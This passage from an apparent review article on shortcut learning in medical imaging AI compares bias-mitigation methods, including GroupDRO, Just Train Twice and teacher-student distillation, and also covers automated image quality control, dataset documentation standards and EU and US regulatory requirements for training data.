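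Worst-group training (GroupDRO) divides the images into the same four groups, calculates the loss for each, and gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss. A network that relies on rulers does badly on malignant lesions without a ruler, so training concentrates on those. Adversarial training, which Bissoto and colleagues tried on skin lesions, penalises features that reveal the attribute. It can be unstable and can remove medical information that overlaps with the attribute.

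All three methods need the attribute for every training image. Just Train Twice avoids this by training one network normally, then training a second with more weight on the images the first misclassified. These may be images on which the shortcut failed, but they may also be images with wrong labels, in which case the extra weight would increase the influence of the labelling errors. Random changes to the images, such as pasting a patch from one image into another (CutMix), do not require the attribute either.

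### Learning from a teacher trained on clean images

Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*, use a small set of clean images to guide training on a large biased one. They first train a "teacher" network on images without the shortcut, usually 20% of the data. Small classifiers attached to its inner layers predict the diagnosis at different depths. A "student" network with similar classifiers then learns from the remaining images by minimising

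loss = error on the labels + the sum over layers of the difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures the difference and is zero when both networks assign the same probabilities. The second term penalises the student for becoming confident because of a mark that the teacher never learned to use.

The researchers tested the method on collapsed lungs in CheXpert (2,914 training images) and skin lesions in ISIC 2017 (1,120 training images). They added an artificial shortcut, either noise over the whole image or a small square, and linked it to the diagnosis in training but not in the test. For a 95% link in training, the table gives the gap in sensitivity between test images where the shortcut pointed to the right diagnosis and those where it pointed to the wrong one. A gap of 1 means the network detects every diseased case in the first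 group and none in the second.

| Training | Lungs, noise | Lungs, fixed square | Skin, noise | Skin, fixed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.96 | 0.86 |
| GroupDRO | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Just Train Twice | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.79 |
| CutMix | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.92 | 0.31 |
| Teacher and student | 0.37 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, on data without the shortcut | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 0.06 |

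The student had the smallest gap of the networks trained on biased data. When the link was 100% in the lung images, the noise lowered the AUC of an ordinarily trained network to 0.46 on X-rays from another hospital. The student reached 0.73, about the same as a network trained without the shortcut (0.74). Matching only the teacher's final output worked much less well, probably because the noise affected the early layers most and a correction at the end came too late.

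The comparison favours the student, because its teacher was trained on clean images while the other methods apparently had none. Boland and colleagues also did not tune those methods for their data. In Yang and colleagues' much larger study of chest X-rays, similar methods nearly closed the gaps between patient groups. A fairer comparison would give every method the same clean images and also test the teacher on its own.

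The method does not need attribute labels for the student's images, but someone must recognise the shortcut to keep it out of the teacher's images. A teacher could easily learn a shortcut that nobody had noticed. For example, many CheXpert images of collapsed lungs show a chest drain, and the "clean" images may have included some of these. Even when only 5% of the teacher's diseased images contained the noise or the fixed square, the student did noticeably worse. But 56 clean skin images were enough to reduce the bias substantially, and a radiologist could check that many images in an afternoon.

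### Automated quality control

AutoQC, software from Selby and colleagues, checks images for problems before training. It evens out brightness differences between manufacturers, removes text and markers, crops borders, corrects rotation, and flags unsuitable images for a person to review. The team developed and tested it on 21,862 chest X-rays from 39 centres in seven countries, with one image per patient.

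The software completely removed the text and markers from 88.5% of the test images and failed wholly or partly on 2.7%. The other 8.9% had no text or markers. In about one image in 200, the software treated jewellery or metal on clothing as a marker and painted over part of the lung. A network trained on the original images to recognise the X-ray view became less accurate when the researchers removed the text, so it had evidently been using the text to identify the view.

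AutoQC detected only 34% of poor-quality images because it missed those with scratches or missing pixels. It detected all the other poor-quality images. Scratches and missing pixels were especially common in one of the collections, so a network could use them to recognise an image's source.

Excluding the flagged images can introduce a new bias if the sickest patients have the worst images. A team should therefore count the images it excludes from each class and device.

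### Documentation

Users of a dataset can correct only for the attributes they know about. STANDING Together, an international project, published 29 recommendations in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets* (Alderman, Palmer and colleagues, 2024). More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Eighteen recommendations cover what the makers of a dataset should document, including the data's origin and limitations. The other 11 are for users, who should test how those limitations affect different groups of patients. The recommendations are voluntary, and teams that cannot meet one should explain why.

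Heinke, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset documentation for responsible AI*, compared five existing documentation formats with these recommendations, which they divided into 51 pieces of information. Healthsheet covered the most, with 29. Thirteen were missing from all five formats, including any bias introduced by labelling. Few teams use the formats. The researchers found them in use for 254 datasets, but found only 18 such documents for health data.

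One of the five is the dataset nutrition label, a web page that summarises a dataset's contents and risks, much like a food label. In *Improving dataset transparency in dermatologic Artificial Intelligence using a dataset nutrition label*, Li, Taylor and colleagues (2025) made one for SLICE-3D, a set of over 400,000 skin lesion images from seven centres. They answered about 60 questions, and two dermatologists reviewed the draft. The label includes warnings that the dataset does not record skin tone, has far more benign than malignant lesions and leaves out some rare cancers. Li and colleagues acknowledge that such labels take expert time and that their effect on models trained on the data is largely unknown.

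The most useful addition for the biases in this field would be a table counting the images with each label by hospital, device and grader. It would take minutes to make and would have immediately shown the separate sources of the COVID-19 datasets.

Documentation also becomes outdated when other researchers find faults or add labels, as they did with the chest drains in the NIH images. *In the Picture* (Jiménez-Sánchez, Avlona and colleagues, 2025) proposes a living review that tracks public medical image datasets and such later additions.

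### Legal requirements

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires training data for high-risk systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Developers must also examine the data for biases that could affect people's health. These requirements did not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026, because the act as adopted sets August 2027 as the starting date for such products. Until then, manufacturers must follow the Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires clinical evidence that a device is safe and performs as intended but has no separate rules for training data.

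In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) likewise judges whether a device is safe and effective, and no statute sets detailed standards for the device's training data. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA recommends that manufacturers describe how they collected and labelled their data and how well the data represent the intended patients. FDA guidance is not legally binding, so a manufacturer may use another approach that satisfies the law.
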